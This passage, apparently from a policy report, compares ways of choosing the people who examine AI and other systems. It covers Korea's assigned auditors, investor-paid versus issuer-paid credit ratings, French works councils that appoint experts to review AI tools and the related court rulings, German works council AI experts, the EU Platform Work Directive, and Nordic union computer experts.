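Some of the apparent benefit may come from changing auditors, regardless of who chooses the new one. The Korean Accounting Association, which evaluated the reforms for the FSC, found that average discretionary accruals at companies due for assignment fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before the assigned auditors arrived. Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that companies took this as proof that the prospect of a new auditor was enough. The explanation is plausible, since an outgoing auditor knows that another auditor will soon review its work. However, other accounting rules also changed in 2019, so the timing alone is weak evidence for it.

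*Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation, Voluntary Auditor Appointments* makes a more direct comparison and finds that assigned auditors did no better on average than freely chosen auditors who had been with their clients for the same length of time. Audit quality fell once assignment ended, but it was no worse at companies that changed auditors for that reason than at companies that changed for other reasons. The fall may therefore be due more to the new auditor's unfamiliarity with the company than to a return to pleasing the client. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a compulsory change of evaluator every few years might bring some of the benefits people hope to get from having regulators choose.

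### The cost of assigned auditors

Companies' strongest complaint is about fees. Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports the association's finding that the average audit fee rose by 84.1% between 2017 and 2021, while audit hours rose by 38.4%. Assignment cannot explain the whole increase, because the 2018 law also added work to the audits of companies that still chose their own auditors. It introduced standard audit hours, which set how long each company's audit should take, and required audits of the internal controls that companies use to prevent errors and fraud.

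The effect of assignment itself on fees is clearer at the companies that entered the periodic system in 2020. Their fees rose by 44.85% that year, as audit hours increased by about 19% and the hourly price by nearly 20%. The hourly price stayed roughly level at companies without assigned auditors, so assignment probably made audits more expensive by taking away companies' power to bargain.

The old fees may have been too low, as they were in Gujarat. Ji cites figures from the accountants' institute showing that hourly fees fell from 102,000 won in 2008 to 78,000 won in 2017, while companies were mostly free to choose their auditors. Higher fees can pay for better work, but in Korea they also went to auditors whose clients could not turn them down.

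The first companies regained their choice of auditor in 2023, and their fees began to fall immediately. *Does Excellence in Corporate Governance Restrain Audit Fee Discounting* (2025) reports that the discounts were significant, but smaller at companies with an audit committee, the part of a board that oversees the auditor. The FSC now lets companies with strong committees choose their own auditors for nine years instead of six. It approved the first three companies in September 2025, according to Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral*.

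By June 2026 the regulator was threatening immediate inspections where audit fees or hours fell without good reason, according to the Herald. In October the FSC announced a review of companies whose audit hours had fallen sharply. *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토* (박, 2026) links the concern to competition between audit firms and to clients who expect a discount because auditors now use AI. The authorities will reconsider the whole periodic system from 2027, according to 이데일리's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026). Fees have risen considerably, but research has still not confirmed that quality has improved.

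### When investors pay for credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for ratings by buying the agencies' publications, and a few smaller agencies still earn their income from investors' subscriptions. The companies and governments that issue bonds now pay the large agencies for ratings. Ratings are easier to check than company accounts because people can later see which borrowers defaulted.

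Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Between those years, while investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy, where an agency has the most to gain from rating generously.

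This pattern is hard to explain by a general change in S&P's methods. The benchmark was another agency's opinion, so the pattern shows that ratings became more favourable, but not that they became less accurate. Issuers also gained the power to withhold both the job and the fee. In Pensamiento and Valdés's social-audit game, the fee alone made no detectable difference.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that subscribers pay. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect the risk of default, so investors who relied on them got less warning. However, Rapid Ratings calculates its grades from financial statements with a quantitative model, while Moody's relies more on its analysts' judgement and tries to avoid changes it may soon have to reverse. Some of the delay could therefore come from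 that policy, which many investors want because a downgrade can force a fund to sell. An agency that changes its ratings more often may also raise more false alarms.

A rating agency paid by investors may also improve the ratings of one paid by issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency then funded by investors, began to cover them. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes gave investors more information. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation once a rival's ratings could make its own look worse. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen ones that already worried investors, which S&P might have watched more closely anyway. Still, this is some of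 the best evidence that people who rely on a report can benefit from a second examiner even when the audited party still chooses the first.

Investors have their own biases. A fund that already owns a bond may want a high rating, particularly if its rules forbid it to hold anything risky, while a fund considering buying the bond would gain from a low one. None of these three papers tests whether an agency's ratings favour what its subscribers own, so they cannot show that investor-paid raters are neutral. Subscribers' opposing interests may partly cancel out, whereas employees who appoint an expert to examine their employer's software are more likely to want the same answer.

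### Regulators and users as selectors

The Korean record offers little evidence that having a regulator choose the auditor is enough to improve audits. In Gujarat, assignment came with back-checks and bonuses for accuracy, whereas Korean auditors face far less checking. The FSS hopes to review each company on the main stock exchange once every ten years and each company on the smaller Kosdaq market once every five, so an assigned auditor can expect to get away with poor work for a long time.

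Korea may soon give assigned auditors more reason to audit well. A proposal described in Asia Economy's *Financial Services Commission* would let mid-sized audit firms with top quality scores audit larger companies. In the last treatment of Hurley and colleagues' experiment, the third party favoured accurate auditors in much the same way.

People who use Korean audits think better of the system of assigned auditors than the audited companies do. In an FSS survey of 156 companies newly assigned an auditor, respondents saw little improvement in quality and complained about high fees. Asia Economy's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests* reports that foreign investment banks, Korean pension funds and rating agencies took a positive view in meetings with the FSS. Both groups have a stake in the matter, since the companies pay for audits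 that investors use for free.

The rating studies, like Mayhew and Pike's experiment, make a stronger case for giving users some control. But investors can pay an agency to rate a company against its wishes because the law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. Job applicants or employees who hired an expert to assess a hiring program would usually find no comparable public record of how the program treats people.

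## French works councils that appoint their own experts

French employees have a way to get at records their employer has not published. Their elected representatives on the *comité social et économique* (CSE), France's works council, can appoint an expert to examine a planned AI tool. The employer has to let the expert in and usually pays most of the fee.

The state designates which experts qualify, and employees, as the people affected, appoint from among them. An employer that objects to the choice has to go to court.

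### From the vote to the report

Under Article L2312-8 of the Labour Code, an employer must consult the works council (CSE) before introducing new technology, such as AI software that assigns shifts. According to the law firm Flichy Grangé's guide *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), this duty applies to companies with at least 50 employees, and they must not start using the technology until the consultation ends.

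The CSE can then appoint an expert under Article L2315-94. OPPBTP's *Article L2315-94 du Code du travail* (2022), a safety organisation's annotated copy of the rule, lists the permitted grounds, which include new technology, important projects that change working conditions, and serious risks to health. Members vote on whether to have an expert and which firm to appoint, according to *Le recours à un expert par le Comité Social et Economique* (2018) from Direccte PACA, the regional labour administration.

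French works councils (CSEs) must choose a firm certified by a body that the national accreditation agency, Cofrac, has approved (OPPBTP, *Article R2315-51 du Code du travail*, 2022). The labour ministry used to approve firms by judging the quality of their reports. Certifiers now check that firms follow procedures on matters such as transparency and continuing training, according to the sociologist Chappe in *Réformer le travail par l'enquête* (2025). A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a firm can examine a machine-learning model. A CSE may hire an uncertified specialist to help with its own work, but it then pays the whole fee.

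The expert normally has about 45 days for the whole inquiry, because a consultation with an expert lasts two months and the report is due 15 days before it ends. The expert must request documents within three days of being appointed and tell the employer the expected cost, scope and duration within ten. If the employer withholds information, Article L2312-15 lets the CSE ask a court to order its release. That request does not suspend the consultation period, although the judge can extend it.

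The CSE ends the process by giving an opinion. The employer must explain what it did about the opinion but does not have to follow it. In May 2026 the union SUD FTV (2026) published a resolution about Overdrive, a production system that reduces staffing at the public broadcaster France Télévisions. All 24 voting members of a CSE there asked for safeguards, including a formal way for employees to raise alarms and regular crisis exercises. They could press management to present these at the next meeting, but management could refuse.

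The employer can challenge in court the CSE's need for an expert, its choice of firm, the terms of the work or the cost. It has ten days to bring each challenge, and the judge has ten days to decide. Under Article L2315-86, a challenge to the need for an expert suspends both the expert's work and the consultation deadline. The employer therefore can't use up the consultation period by bringing such a challenge, which also delays its own project.

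The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) shows a gap in this protection. Konbini, an online media company, planned to make nine people redundant, and on 22 October 2024 its CSE voted to appoint an expert to study the effect on working conditions. The company sued on 4 November, and a judge annulled the vote on 18 March 2025 because the reorganisation was still only an outline. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes, agreed. It also held that the lawsuit had not paused the separate consultation on the redundancies, since the law provides no expert for fewer than ten redundancies. That consultation had expired on 22 November, almost four months before the judge's ruling. The case did not involve AI, but a company that introduced AI and cut nine jobs at the same time might be able to complete the job cuts before a dispute over an expert on the software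 was settled.

### Who pays

Guidance differs on who pays for the expert. When the subject is new technology, Direccte PACA's table splits the cost 80% to the employer and 20% to the works council (CSE). *Tableau de bord des leviers réglementaires et des outils juridiques à mobiliser*, a guide to digital tools from the CFDT, one of France's largest union confederations, tells representatives that the CSE must pay from its own operating budget.

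The labour administration is right, as the full text of the rule in OPPBTP's *Article L2315-80 du Code du travail* (2022) shows. The article first lists the inquiries for which the employer pays the full cost, such as those into a serious health risk, and new technology is not on that list. The CFDT seems to have read only this part. For other one-off consultations, the CSE pays 20% from its operating budget and the employer pays 80%. If that budget is too small, the employer pays everything, provided the CSE has not moved a surplus from it into social and cultural activities in the previous three years.

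Suppose an expert quotes 25 days at €1,600 a day to examine the shift-scheduling software, or €40,000 in total.

| The CSE's position | CSE pays | Employer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money in its operating budget | €8,000 | €32,000 |
| Too little money, no transfer in the past three years | Nothing | €40,000 |
| Too little money, but a transfer two years ago | €8,000, which it has to find | €32,000 |

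A CSE that relied on the CFDT's guide would expect to pay €40,000 and might give up on the idea.

The CFDT suggests raising AI in the regular consultation on social policy, working conditions and employment, where the employer pays the expert accountant's full fee and the works council does not have to pay 20%. However, that consultation covers the whole company's policy, so the expert may have little time for any one tool.

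French employers pay for an expert they did not choose. In Pensamiento and Valdés's social-audit game, suppliers under the same arrangement received no detectable favours. But French employers can contest the expert's estimate and final bill in court, which gives the expert some reason not to antagonise them.

### What the courts have decided about AI

Many employers have introduced AI tools without consulting anyone, and most recent disputes are about that. CSEs usually bring these cases in urgent proceedings, where a judge can stop an obvious breach of the law without settling every question between the parties.

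| Ruling | AI tool | Consultation | Use of the tool | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 | Several applications in a "pilot" | Already under way | Suspended until it ended | No reported decision |
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Writing and transcription tools at a trade publisher | Required | Suspended until it ended | No reported decision |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | Generative AI platform and staff chatbot at France Télévisions | Required for the platform only | Platform suspended | No request for one; request for technical documents refused |
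| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Skills and CV software at CS Group | Required | Suspended until it ended | Left to a different procedure |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Four-month trial of Copilot 365 | Not required | Trial not suspended | Appointment annulled |
| Paris Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant | Required | Suspended until it ended | No reported decision |

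The first Nanterre case was about timing. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, by CMS, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the company told its CSE about the applications in January 2024 but opened a consultation only in September, after the CSE had sued. Employees were meanwhile using some of the tools. The company called this an experiment, but the judge treated it as a first deployment. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, a judge in Créteil was the first to expressly class AI as new technology under Article L2312-8. The publisher had to stop using the tools, though its internal working groups on AI could continue.

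The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) concerned two tools at France Télévisions: MedIAGen, a platform through which employees use generative AI, and Raiponse, a chatbot that answers their questions about personnel matters. About 800 people already had MedIAGen, and the company wanted to give it to everyone. The judge ruled for the company on Raiponse but suspended MedIAGen and ordered a consultation, with a penalty of €1,500 a day for delay.

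Raiponse was a harder case. The CSE had given an opinion on the first version in 2022, and the new version replaced its older language software with a large language model. Employees' representatives worried that wrong answers might lead people to give up rights they had. The judge replied that this risk already existed, since the old version answered only about 85% of questions correctly, and that the new one merely added topics and documents. But the order gives no error rate for the new version. An expert could have put the same few hundred questions to both versions and compared the answers. However, the CSE could appoint an expert on new technology only if the change legally counted as new technology, which the comparison would have helped to decide.

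The court also refused to make France Télévisions hand over a long list of documents about MedIAGen, including some on its decision criteria, the data it used and the checks on its reliability. It called the request premature, because the CSE could complain about missing information only after the consultation had begun.

CS Group, an information technology company with 2,241 employees, faced a similar claim from its CSE in November 2025. The company wanted to replace the CV program used by two of its business units with two company-wide programs, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. The CSE had voted on 17 September to appoint an expert. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), published by the CFDT, the CSE got much less than it asked for.

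| What the CSE asked for | What it got |
|---|---|
| A consultation, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for delay | A consultation, with a penalty of €500 a day for up to 90 days |
| Suspension of both programs | Suspension, with the same penalty |
| An order to respect the expert's appointment and supply the information the expert requested, with a penalty of €1,000 a day | No decision, because the claim belonged in a different procedure |
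| Failing a consultation, a court-appointed expert to analyse the software and its algorithms | No decision, because the main claim had succeeded |
| €4,000 towards its legal costs | €2,000 |

The judgment protected the employees' right to give an opinion but did not help their expert get access to the software. More than four months after the vote, the expert still had no court order for access. The CSE would have to use the accelerated procedure under Article L2312-15 to get one.

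The Copilot case is the only one of the six in which a court ruled on whether the CSE could have its expert, and the CSE lost. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* explains that the CSE had appointed an expert to force a consultation on Microsoft's AI assistant, arguing that the assistant was an important project that would change working conditions. The judge annulled the appointment for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. Volunteers were trying the tool for four months with no decision yet to deploy it, and its effect on their work seemed very limited.

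The legal ground may have affected the outcome. The Paris judge in the France Télévisions case had held that new technology no longer has to be "important" under the Code and only needs to be capable of affecting workers. CMS doubts that the new-technology ground would have won the Copilot case, because the CSE would still have needed to show a foreseeable effect. The Court of Appeal's judgment of May 2026 helps CSEs show that a technology is new. Flichy Grangé reports that it only has to be new to the company, however common it is elsewhere and even if some employees already use it on their own initiative. The court still took care to find that the editorial assistant was likely to affect people's work significantly.

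Older rulings on experts are divided too. The CFDT describes a 2016 Paris case about software that suggested answers to bank advisers or similar staff. The judge allowed an expert partly because the longer-term effects of a system that kept learning were hard to foresee. In 2018 the Cour de cassation refused an expert for software that sorted mail and answered simple letters, because nobody had shown that it harmed working conditions. In 2022 a court in Pontoise held that the novelty of AI justified an expert. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* describes the recent trend as favourable to consultation but less clear on experts.

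Together these rulings make it hard for a CSE to decide when to vote. If it votes during a short trial, it risks appointing its expert too early, but if it waits, employees may come to depend on the tool before anyone has examined it. The Copilot trial lasted four months, twice as long as a full consultation with an expert.

### What the experts get to see

French law gives a works council's expert stronger rights of access than METR has at Anthropic. The expert can enter the workplace, watch people work, speak to them and obtain the necessary documents, and a court can enforce these rights. But according to the orders and the lawyers' summaries, none of the six AI rulings made an employer give technical evidence to an expert.

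Chappe interviewed 36 experts who study health and working conditions for works councils (CSEs), and he analysed 21 of their reports. Over half had trained in ergonomics or the psychology of work, and most of the others he describes came from sociology. The experts rely mainly on interviews, but also use observation and sometimes questionnaires. Their reports centre on the gap between how managers plan work and how people actually do it.

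These methods would suit some questions about AI better than others. An expert studying the shift-scheduling software might discover that supervisors spend an hour a day correcting its rosters, or that employees no longer dare to ask for a swap, and testing the model alone would reveal neither. But interviews would be a poor way to find out whether the software gives part-time staff slightly worse shifts. That would require statistical analysis of the assignment data. CS Group's CSE seems to have recognised this, since it asked the court to appoint an expert who would have analysed the algorithms and checked whether the programs could monitor employees.

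The CSE can demand documents from the employer, but the employer may not have the technical evidence either. The software's maker may hold it instead, as happened with Michigan's unemployment system. The judge had to rely partly on an email from Napta's maker to establish what the CS Group software did, and gave that email limited weight as evidence about Cornerstone Skills.

Information can also arrive late for more ordinary reasons. According to minutes of a May 2026 meeting at France Télévisions, published by SUD FTV (2026), enthusiastic technicians had often started AI tests in the production department themselves. Committee members asked for a fuller account of the tests and methods, but management was keeping it for the central CSE's consultation at the end of the month.

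Experts complain of similar problems in other fields. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2025) records sworn testimony from three firms, Groupe Alpha, Cidecos and Syndex, to a parliamentary inquiry into redundancy plans. Jean-Marie Michelucci, who runs Cidecos, called the two-month limit clearly insufficient. His colleague Lilian Brissaud said they usually received very brief information when examining companies' strategies, with no projections or scenarios. These firms would earn more from longer investigations, but Chappe's interviewees also regretted having no time to develop their results further, and he saw their haste in the reports' standardised writing.

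### Commitment and independence

Chappe found that French experts all saw their work as *for* employees and their representatives, because the law created it to offset the employer's power. They don't claim to be neutral between employers and employees. The profession grew out of the union movement and began to gain some independence from the confederations in the 1990s.

Experts disagree about what this commitment requires. Some, more often sociologists, treat presenting a report as a confrontation and accuse others of being too accommodating. One of them rehearses the presentation with a colleague as a role-play. Experts with a background in ergonomics usually want to persuade managers by describing work the managers have never seen, and they criticise colleagues who attack the boss without caring whether anything changes. Most experts combine the two approaches. One of the more combative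 ones told Chappe how pleased he was when a director, whom he called the "enemy", thanked him privately for a useful report.

Experts can be honest under either approach, and an openly committed expert may still report accurately. But the experiments on adversarial allegiance suggest that commitment can also affect experts' judgement without their noticing. The CSE can also influence the inquiry more directly. Chappe reports that representatives sometimes press experts to interview as many employees as possible, because the interviews give people a chance to speak. Employers may discourage employees from taking part, and either kind of pressure can skew the sample.

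Expert firms depend on employee representatives for future work, much as company-chosen auditors depend on managers, and some also sell the representatives training. This gives the firms a reason to find the problems that the CSE suspects. But a small minority of the reports Chappe read used management theory and treated employees' objections as resistance to change, which the employer needed to overcome.

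If French experts are biased towards finding problems, their favourable findings deserve the most trust, like those of the employees' auditor in the worked example. Nobody has measured how biased they are. Measuring this would require a second expert, chosen by someone else, to examine the same workplace.

### What the reports find and change

One of the reports that Chappe describes comes close to an inquiry into AI. An organisation that served the public had moved much of its reception work online, and the CSE called in an expert over a serious risk to health. In a 150-page report with many quotations from employees, the expert argued that losing direct contact with the public had taken much of the meaning out of the work. The seven pages of recommendations were fairly general and included training and more opportunities to discuss how people did their jobs. Syndex (2025) gives a more practical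 example from a company reorganisation. Its experts found a risk of overwork during the changeover and suggested extra staff and lower individual targets until it was over.

These findings go beyond what a bias test or safety benchmark would cover, but neither example lets us check how many problems the experts missed or exaggerated. Chappe's sample is also not representative, because about half of the 21 reports came from a single firm and one expert supplied a large share of them.

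There is even less evidence on expert reviews of AI. No expert report on an AI tool seems to have been published in full, and the accounts of the six rulings do not include any expert's findings about the software. Useful reports may exist, but experts write them for the CSE and have a duty of confidentiality. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether experts chosen by French employees find faults in AI that companies' own tests miss.

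Most of Chappe's interviewees were pessimistic about their influence on employers. One described a personnel director who opened every annual negotiation by showing the only text she would sign. The representatives commissioned a report anyway, so that they could tell employees the employer was responsible if nothing improved. Experts also complained that many representatives do not read the reports. The experts partly blamed the 2017 reforms, which merged the specialised health and safety committee (CHSCT) into the busier CSE.

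Experts sometimes succeeded. Managers at an organisation with a public-service mission suspended a plan for shared desks after experts showed that it would not work for some teams. A report sometimes has more effect outside the meeting, because labour inspectors can use it and an employer that has been warned in writing will find it harder to claim later that an accident was unforeseeable. So even when managers are free to ignore an opinion, an expert can give them a legal reason to act on it.

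Syndex made the strongest claim about results. Paul Motte, who leads its work on redundancies, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the firm's analysis led to fewer job cuts in 50% of the cases where it examined working conditions. This is the firm's own estimate, and nothing shows what would have happened without its analysis. Employers may also announce more cuts than they need so that they can concede some. Large redundancy plans need approval from the labour administration, so an expert's criticism has more force there than in a consultation on software.

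Few committees used experts even when employers paid the whole cost. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale cited labour ministry figures of about 1,300 expert reports a year for 26,000 CHSCTs, or one per committee every 20 years. The rate probably differed widely between companies with strong unions and the rest. The figures also predate the CSE and the present interest in AI, but they suggest that most workplaces will go without an expert even when they have a right to one.

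### Employers' objections

Cost and delay are the most concrete objections. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau argues that suspending a tool already in use always costs something, and that judges should weigh this against what a late consultation can still achieve. His argument has merit when the employer had no good reason to think it needed to consult. But employers cause some of the delay. The company in the first Nanterre case waited about eight months between announcing its tools and opening a consultation, four times as long as a consultation with an expert normally takes.

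The CSE's 20% share of the fee is meant to make representatives think before they spend. In *Amendement n° 299*, Fiat, Autain and colleagues objected that CSEs had less money than the bodies they replaced and that the charge would weaken them. They wanted employers to pay the whole fee. The share probably deters some needless inquiries, but it also deters useful ones, and a CSE cannot know in advance which inquiries will be useful.

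Loiseau also objects to consultation on mere suspicion. He thinks a CSE should identify a foreseeable risk first, rather than use an expert to justify the consultation afterwards. This would prevent speculative investigations, but employees would have to describe the effects of software before an expert had examined it. The 2016 Paris ruling avoids this problem by treating uncertainty about a learning system's effects as a reason to call in an expert. A reasonable compromise would require some evidence that the tool will affect people's work, such as a plan to use its data in annual appraisals, and leave the expert to assess the size of the effect.

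Employers can fairly call the experts partisan. A decree of August 2020 requires recommendations to be as objective as possible and to follow from a diagnosis, but certification now focuses on procedure. The best reply is that the employer already chooses the software, hears the vendor's case for it and makes the final decision, so a committed expert adds an argument that might otherwise be missing. That reply depends on the CSE's opinion not being binding. Michelucci proposed giving CSEs a veto that would suspend a plan while a judge examined irregularities. If employees gained a similar power over AI tools, an exaggerated report could do serious damage, and employers would have a much stronger case for having a second expert check it.

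## Technology experts for unions and works councils outside France

German works councils have something close to the veto that Michelucci wants for French ones. An employer cannot introduce software capable of monitoring employees until the works council agrees or a conciliation committee decides. The councils can also call in experts at the employer's expense, but the employer has to agree to the expert first.

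### Germany's right to an AI expert

Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act, the law on German works councils, has allowed councils to use outside experts since 1972. The council must need the expert for one of its legal duties. Employers often dispute the need, and may argue that the council could use their IT department, a training course or advice from the union instead. Since a 2021 reform, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI as part of its duties, and the employer cannot offer evidence to the contrary. The council and the employer can also agree on a permanent AI expert.

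The Act does not define AI, so an employer could still argue that its shift-scheduling software is not AI because it only follows rules written by programmers. The council would then have to show that it needed an expert, as it did before 2021. The Federal Labour Court has made this easier, according to the works council handbook *Gut beraten!* (Michalke, Grüninger and Ruf, 2018). In 2014 the court held that council members need not take a course before calling in an expert. In 2015 it wrote that councils should first learn all they can inside the company, but that the law does not offer in-house specialists as a way for employers to limit their costs.

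After the reform, the council and the employer still have to agree on the person, the fee and the scope of the work. The council votes, sends the employer the expert's offer and waits for written consent. Silence does not count as consent, so an employer can hold up the work by not answering. If the employer refuses, a German council has to ask a labour court to override the refusal, whereas in France it is the employer who has to go to court to stop an expert.

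Courts have not always sided with employers on cost. In 2011 a company in Rhineland-Palatinate refused to pay its council's expert €1,650 a day, arguing that local experts charged €600. The regional labour court found that the higher rate was within the normal market range. Some employers avoid such disputes by offering the council an annual budget for experts, for example €20,000, which it can spend without asking. At €1,650 a day that buys 12 days of work, while the 25 days in the French example would cost €41,250. Michalke and colleagues advise councils to accept a budget only if they keep their legal right to an expert. TBS NRW, the union-linked advice centre that published the handbook, supplies such experts itself, so it gains when councils use them more.

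The employer's say over which expert is chosen could have some value, because a limited veto can remove much of the bias in the employees' choice while leaving that choice with them. In the worked example with five candidate auditors, employees who pick the strictest get a false alarm about a safe system 57.8% of the time. If the employer may strike out one candidate and removes the strictest, the employees' next choice raises a false alarm 18.1% of the time and still clears a hazardous system only 0.3% of the time. If the employer may strike out two, the employees end up with the middle candidate, who makes each kind of mistake 3.1% of the time.

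German employers have no such limit, and can refuse one candidate after another until a court intervenes. Michalke and colleagues describe employers who reject an expert they found uncomfortable or too insistent in earlier talks. An expert who hopes to work at many companies therefore has a reason to avoid seeming difficult. Germany also has no equivalent of the French certificate, so anyone can call themselves an expert. The council has to judge the person's competence, and defend its judgement in court if the employer objects.

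### What the German expert gets to see

The Act does not list what an AI expert may inspect. In practice the expert relies on the works council's own right to information. Michalke and colleagues say that experts need access to the premises, workstations and internal information, and that the law binds them to the same secrecy as council members. Some employers also ask them to sign confidentiality agreements with heavy penalties.

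In the handbook's typical case, the employer plans to introduce new software and gives the council documents that are incomplete, full of jargon and partly in English. The head of IT offers to explain, but the council still can't tell how to prevent managers from using the software to monitor performance. An expert can interpret the documents and ask better questions, but has so far seen only what the employer wrote about the system.

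Councils can often achieve more because the employer needs their signature. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act gives them *co-determination*, the right to decide jointly with the employer, over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by the employers' association Südwesttextil, accepts that this right covers any AI system that makes such monitoring even theoretically possible. A council can therefore decline to sign until its expert has watched the software run and asked for changes. Michalke and colleagues remark that employers suddenly stop worrying about the expert's cost when they urgently need an agreement.

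A council loses that leverage when the employer cannot use the tool to monitor anyone. Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *BR-Rechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025) cites a January 2024 decision in which the Hamburg labour court found no such co-determination right over ChatGPT, because employees used it through their own accounts and the employer could not see the data. A council in this position can still have an AI expert, since the right to one applies to all its duties, but it cannot use the monitoring rule to hold the tool back until the expert is satisfied.

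The BVAU, an association of companies' in-house employment lawyers, objected to the 2021 rule before it passed. It told the Bundestag that agreements on software already took immense effort and often produced only a promise not to use any performance data. It argued that guaranteeing an expert for every "so-called" AI product would add considerably to the work. The complaint is fair for minor tools, since the law presumes an expert is necessary however little is at stake. But the employer can still contest the number of days the expert bills, so the bill for a minor tool should be small.

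Few good figures exist on how often councils use the AI rule. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, though larger companies usually do. The rulings concern fees, training and co-determination, not the experts' findings about AI, which are almost never public, as in France.

### An expert for platform workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, extends the idea to people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them, or to change such systems substantially. Under Article 13(3), the representatives may use "an expert of their choice" as far as they need one to examine the matter and form an opinion, and the text gives the platform no say in the choice.

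The platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned and the cost is proportionate. Because the threshold applies country by country, a platform with 1,000 workers split evenly across five countries need not pay for an expert in any of them. Member states may limit how often representatives can ask for an expert, provided the help remains effective.

Employment status matters even more, because Article 13 covers only workers who have an employment relationship. Representatives of the genuinely self-employed get certain data-protection rights under Article 15, but no expert. A platform with 100 office staff and 3,000 couriers it treats as self-employed could argue that it falls below the threshold until a court or authority decides that the couriers are employees. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli,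 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as an independent contractor. The directive makes misclassification easier to challenge by presuming employment where the platform controls the work, but couriers may have to win that dispute before anyone will pay for their expert.

Article 13 also does not mention source code, decision records or a right to test the system. Under Article 21, national courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, but only once legal proceedings have begun. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut access to shifts for riders who had missed work, even because of sickness or a strike. To detect this, an expert would need records of who was absent and what shifts the system offered them afterwards, since the platform's explanation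 of how it ranks riders might not be enough.

The penalties for a platform that refuses to consult or to pay an expert are less certain than those for breaching other parts of the directive. Breaches of the data-protection rules in Articles 7 to 11 can bring fines up to the ceiling in the EU's general data-protection law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Those fines don't extend to the consultation and expert rules in Article 13, so each state sets its own penalties, and the directive requires only that these be effective, dissuasive and proportionate. States can also let unions and employers agree on different consultation arrangements, as long as workers keep the same overall protection.

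The directive required national rules to be in force by 2 December 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive. ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas* reported on 1 December, the day before the deadline, that Lithuania's parliament had passed the changes by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The changes apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*, so platforms did not yet have to follow them when the deadline passed.

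Simet and Bacciarelli list Germany among eight countries that have published no draft. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that on 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the government for a bill. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. A directive generally does not bind private companies until national law puts it into effect, so representatives in most of the EU cannot yet rely on Article 13 against a platform.

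It is unclear what rules the four countries that met the deadline have set for experts. The Lithuanian parliament's announcement covers employment status, human oversight of automated decisions and data protection, but does not mention experts. The most important choices in every country will be how often representatives can ask for an expert and who decides whether the expert's fee is proportionate. A limit of one expert a year, for instance, would be of little use to couriers whose app changes every few months.

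### Norway and Sweden

Scandinavian unions began using their own computer experts in the early 1970s, when the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped invent object-oriented programming. Companies were introducing computer systems to plan and control production, and the union wanted its members to be able to judge these systems for themselves. Public research money paid for the work, so the researchers did not depend on employers for their fees.

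Nygaard's team first planned to study the systems and write reports for the union, but realised that local branches would have little use for reports written by outsiders. Instead, workers at several factories formed groups that investigated the systems at their own plants, with the researchers' help, and decided what to demand. The team also wrote teaching materials. In the end, the team counted only the actions the unions took with this knowledge as results.

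This role differs from that of most auditors. The Norwegian project avoided the French problem of unread reports by having union members do much of the investigating. They knew how planning systems worked on the factory floor, which an outsider could not have learned from company documents. But they were no more neutral than a committed expert, and few workplaces could have called on a researcher like Nygaard.

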